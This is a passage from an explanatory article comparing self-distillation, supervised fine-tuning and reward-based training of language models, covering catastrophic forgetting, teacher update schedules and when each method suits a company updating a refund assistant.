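An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. SDFT's lead is larger on these questions, which suggests that the model learned to use the facts, not just memorise answers. Still, the best results came from giving the right article to a model without this training. For a fact that may change again, such as the length of the refund window, the company should probably put the current rule in the prompt and use training for skills.

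SDFT also helps when demonstrations give answers without the reasoning behind them, as human demonstrations usually do. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers that included no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average output from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, because the model imitated the brief answers. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the output only to 4,180 tokens.

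Models wrote many of the demonstrations in these experiments, including GPT-4o for chemistry. The results therefore show a better way to use demonstrations, whether a person or a model wrote them. The Keeta assistant provides some evidence from real use, since it also learned better from a few hundred corrections through self-distillation than through SFT.

#### Costs and limits

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes roughly four times as long, because the student has to generate replies during training. The computation may still cost little compared with the staff time spent on the demonstrations.

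Small models may not understand a demonstration well enough to teach from it. On chemistry, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while SDFT was four points better on the 7-billion model and seven points better on the 14-billion model. SDFT also preserves a model's style, which makes it a poor choice when the style needs to change. For example, the researchers had difficulty using it to teach a model that normally answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

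The student can also copy patterns that make sense only for the teacher, such as beginning a reply with "Based on the text..." when the student was given no text. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss largely prevented this.

Outdated demonstrations remain a problem for the refund company. A teacher shown last year's approval of a 30-hour claim will probably recommend approval, and the student will learn the old rule in its own words. A teacher can also disregard a correct demonstration. Sick and colleagues found that a teacher can fall back on its existing knowledge when a hint seems implausible, so a model with a strong prior for the 48-hour window might not follow a demonstration that correctly refuses a claim. Including the new rule in the teacher's prompt should help, and the company can check the teacher's decisions on a few dozen claims before training the student.

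### When self-distillation forgets more

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang et al., July 2026) reports much worse results for a related method, *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO). Its teacher sees an earlier correct solution to the problem. As in SDFT, the student writes its own answer and learns from the teacher at every token.

A moving teacher can start a harmful loop. At each step, its parameters become

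$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, 60% of the original teacher remains after ten steps and 8% after fifty. If the student starts to overuse a phrase, the teacher soon gives that phrase a higher probability too, and the next update makes the student use it more.

A frozen teacher avoids this loop but becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues got better results by copying the student into the teacher every ten steps and keeping it fixed in between. This scored 72.9% on average over five benchmarks, compared with 71.9% for the frozen teacher and 65.3% for the 5% teacher. When they moved the teacher by the same overall amount as the 5% rule, but in occasional jumps, the average was 71.8%. So moving the teacher constantly seems to do more harm than using a recent copy of the student.

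#### Four tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With the 5% teacher, the model's scores fell to almost zero on every benchmark during the tool-use stage. The model endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in the mathematics and science tasks, although the tool-use tasks don't need it. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss only partly prevented the collapse.

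The frozen teacher avoided this, but the model still lost most of its ability to use tools.

| Benchmark | Before training | SDPO with frozen teacher, after all four stages | GRPO, after all four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 32.71 | 34.38 | 57.29 |
| Science | 50.54 | 70.71 | 61.85 |
| Tool use | 48.90 | 9.93 | 57.72 |
| Coding | 56.39 | 61.77 | 64.68 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.60 | 52.55 | 69.90 |

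SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.42% in mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.67% for GRPO, but later stages erased nearly all of this gain. SDPO's tool-use score fell from 48.49% to 37.35% during the tool-use stage itself, and then to 9.93% during the coding stage. GRPO ended above the starting model on all ten benchmarks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because SDPO used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and four times as many questions per step. Both differences can move a model further from its starting point. The damage also varied between models. On a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the average barely changed over the four stages with a frozen teacher, from 46.0% to 45.6%, while GRPO raised it to 59.9%.

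Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the extra forgetting. On-policy sampling determines which partial answers the model trains on, but the teacher determines what the model learns to write next. Suppose a model is right half the time and splits its right answers evenly between two wordings. A reward for correctness makes both wordings twice as common, which moves the model $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats from where it started. A teacher that has seen only one wording may favour only that one, and fully imitating it would move the model $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. They prove that a teacher's target is never closer to the starting model than the closest policy with the same success rate. Their explanation still depends on the link between distance and forgetting, which Chen and colleagues questioned.

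#### Tasks at a middling distance

Wang and colleagues also studied which other abilities decline after a model is trained on a single task. They measured the distance between tasks as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between embeddings of their questions. Performance mostly improved on tasks very similar to the training task or very different from it, and fell most on tasks at intermediate distances.

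| Training task | Test | MMD | Change with frozen teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition mathematics | 0.006 | +23.7 |
| Mathematics | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.067 | −4.2 |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | 0.220 | −7.1 |
| Science | Tool use (BFCLv4) | 0.252 | −1.5 |
| Science | Logic puzzles | 0.327 | +8.2 |
| Tool use | Logic puzzles | 0.433 | +4.9 |

The researchers' explanation is that training affects a moderately similar task without teaching the model anything useful for it. The evidence is limited because they chose these pairs as representative cases, and four of the six moderately similar cases they list involve GPQA, which may simply be easy to damage. The result still gives the refund company a reason to test related tasks first, such as cancellations and courier complaints, because a general-knowledge test could miss the damage.

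If the company finds such damage, it may not have to discard the model. Wang and colleagues averaged the parameters of the mathematics model with those of the starting model. Averaging lowered accuracy in competition mathematics from 56.4% to 51.7%, but raised GPQA accuracy from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the starting model's 62.9%.

### Why the two sets of results can both hold

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared self-distillation mainly with SFT, while Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with GRPO. Self-distillation may cause less forgetting than SFT but more than GRPO. The results fit this order in the one task sequence where Wang and colleagues also tested SFT. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at an average of 51.6% and, after three tasks, ended at 71.8% with GRPO, 11.6% with SDPO (a self-distillation method) and 0% with SFT.

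The experiments also differ in ways that could make SDPO less stable. Its answers could be up to 14,336 tokens long, compared with 2,048 for SDFT's skill tasks, so training had many more chances to reinforce an unwanted habit. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used a larger model and chose the learning rate and teacher speed that worked best on validation data from the new task. In their own sequence of three tasks, the model trained with SDFT kept each skill while learning the next. No experiment here changes only one of these factors, so it isn't clear which matters most.

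The SDFT results are probably the better guide for a single update with short replies and good demonstrations. A company that plans to update the same model every month should give more weight to the four-task sequence and retest earlier abilities after every update.

### Choosing the text example by example

A company can also rewrite its training data and keep using ordinary SFT. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a procedure that makes a separate choice for each example.

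1. The model tries the task by itself. If its answer is correct, that answer becomes the training text.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the demonstration and solves the task again in its own words. A correct second answer becomes the training text.
3. If the second answer is also wrong, the demonstration itself becomes the training text.

Suppose the company has 1,000 grocery claims that staff have decided. The assistant gets 600 right on its own and another 300 after it reads the staff's reply. Only the remaining 100 need the staff's wording, so 90% of the training examples are in the assistant's own style. The human decisions are still essential, because they determine which answers count as correct and guide the second attempts.

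The procedure needs a reliable way to compare answers, which is easy for a refund decision and harder for an apology. The rewritten text also goes out of date as the model changes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest repeating the procedure before each pass through the data, since text from the starting model alone did not prevent forgetting. The company should record the second group of answers as "mixed".

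### Choosing a training method

| Condition | Method it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model still fails when it has the demonstration in its prompt | Direct imitation | It can't act as its own teacher |
| The new format or style is itself the goal | Direct imitation | Self-distillation tends to preserve the old style |
| The model has one narrow job, and other abilities don't matter | Direct imitation | It is the cheapest method, and forgetting does little harm |
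| Demonstrations are good, but no reliable automatic check exists | Self-distillation | It needs no reward |
| The model reasons before answering, but the demonstrations contain only answers | Self-distillation | Direct imitation can shorten the reasoning and lower accuracy |
| A reliable check exists, and the model is already right some of the time | Reward-based training | It can make existing right answers more common with little forgetting |
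| The same model will learn many tasks in turn, each with a reliable check | Reward-based training | GRPO kept earlier skills best in the four-task sequence |
| A reliable check exists, but the model is almost never right | Imitation or self-distillation first, then reward-based training | The model needs some right answers before a reward can reinforce them |
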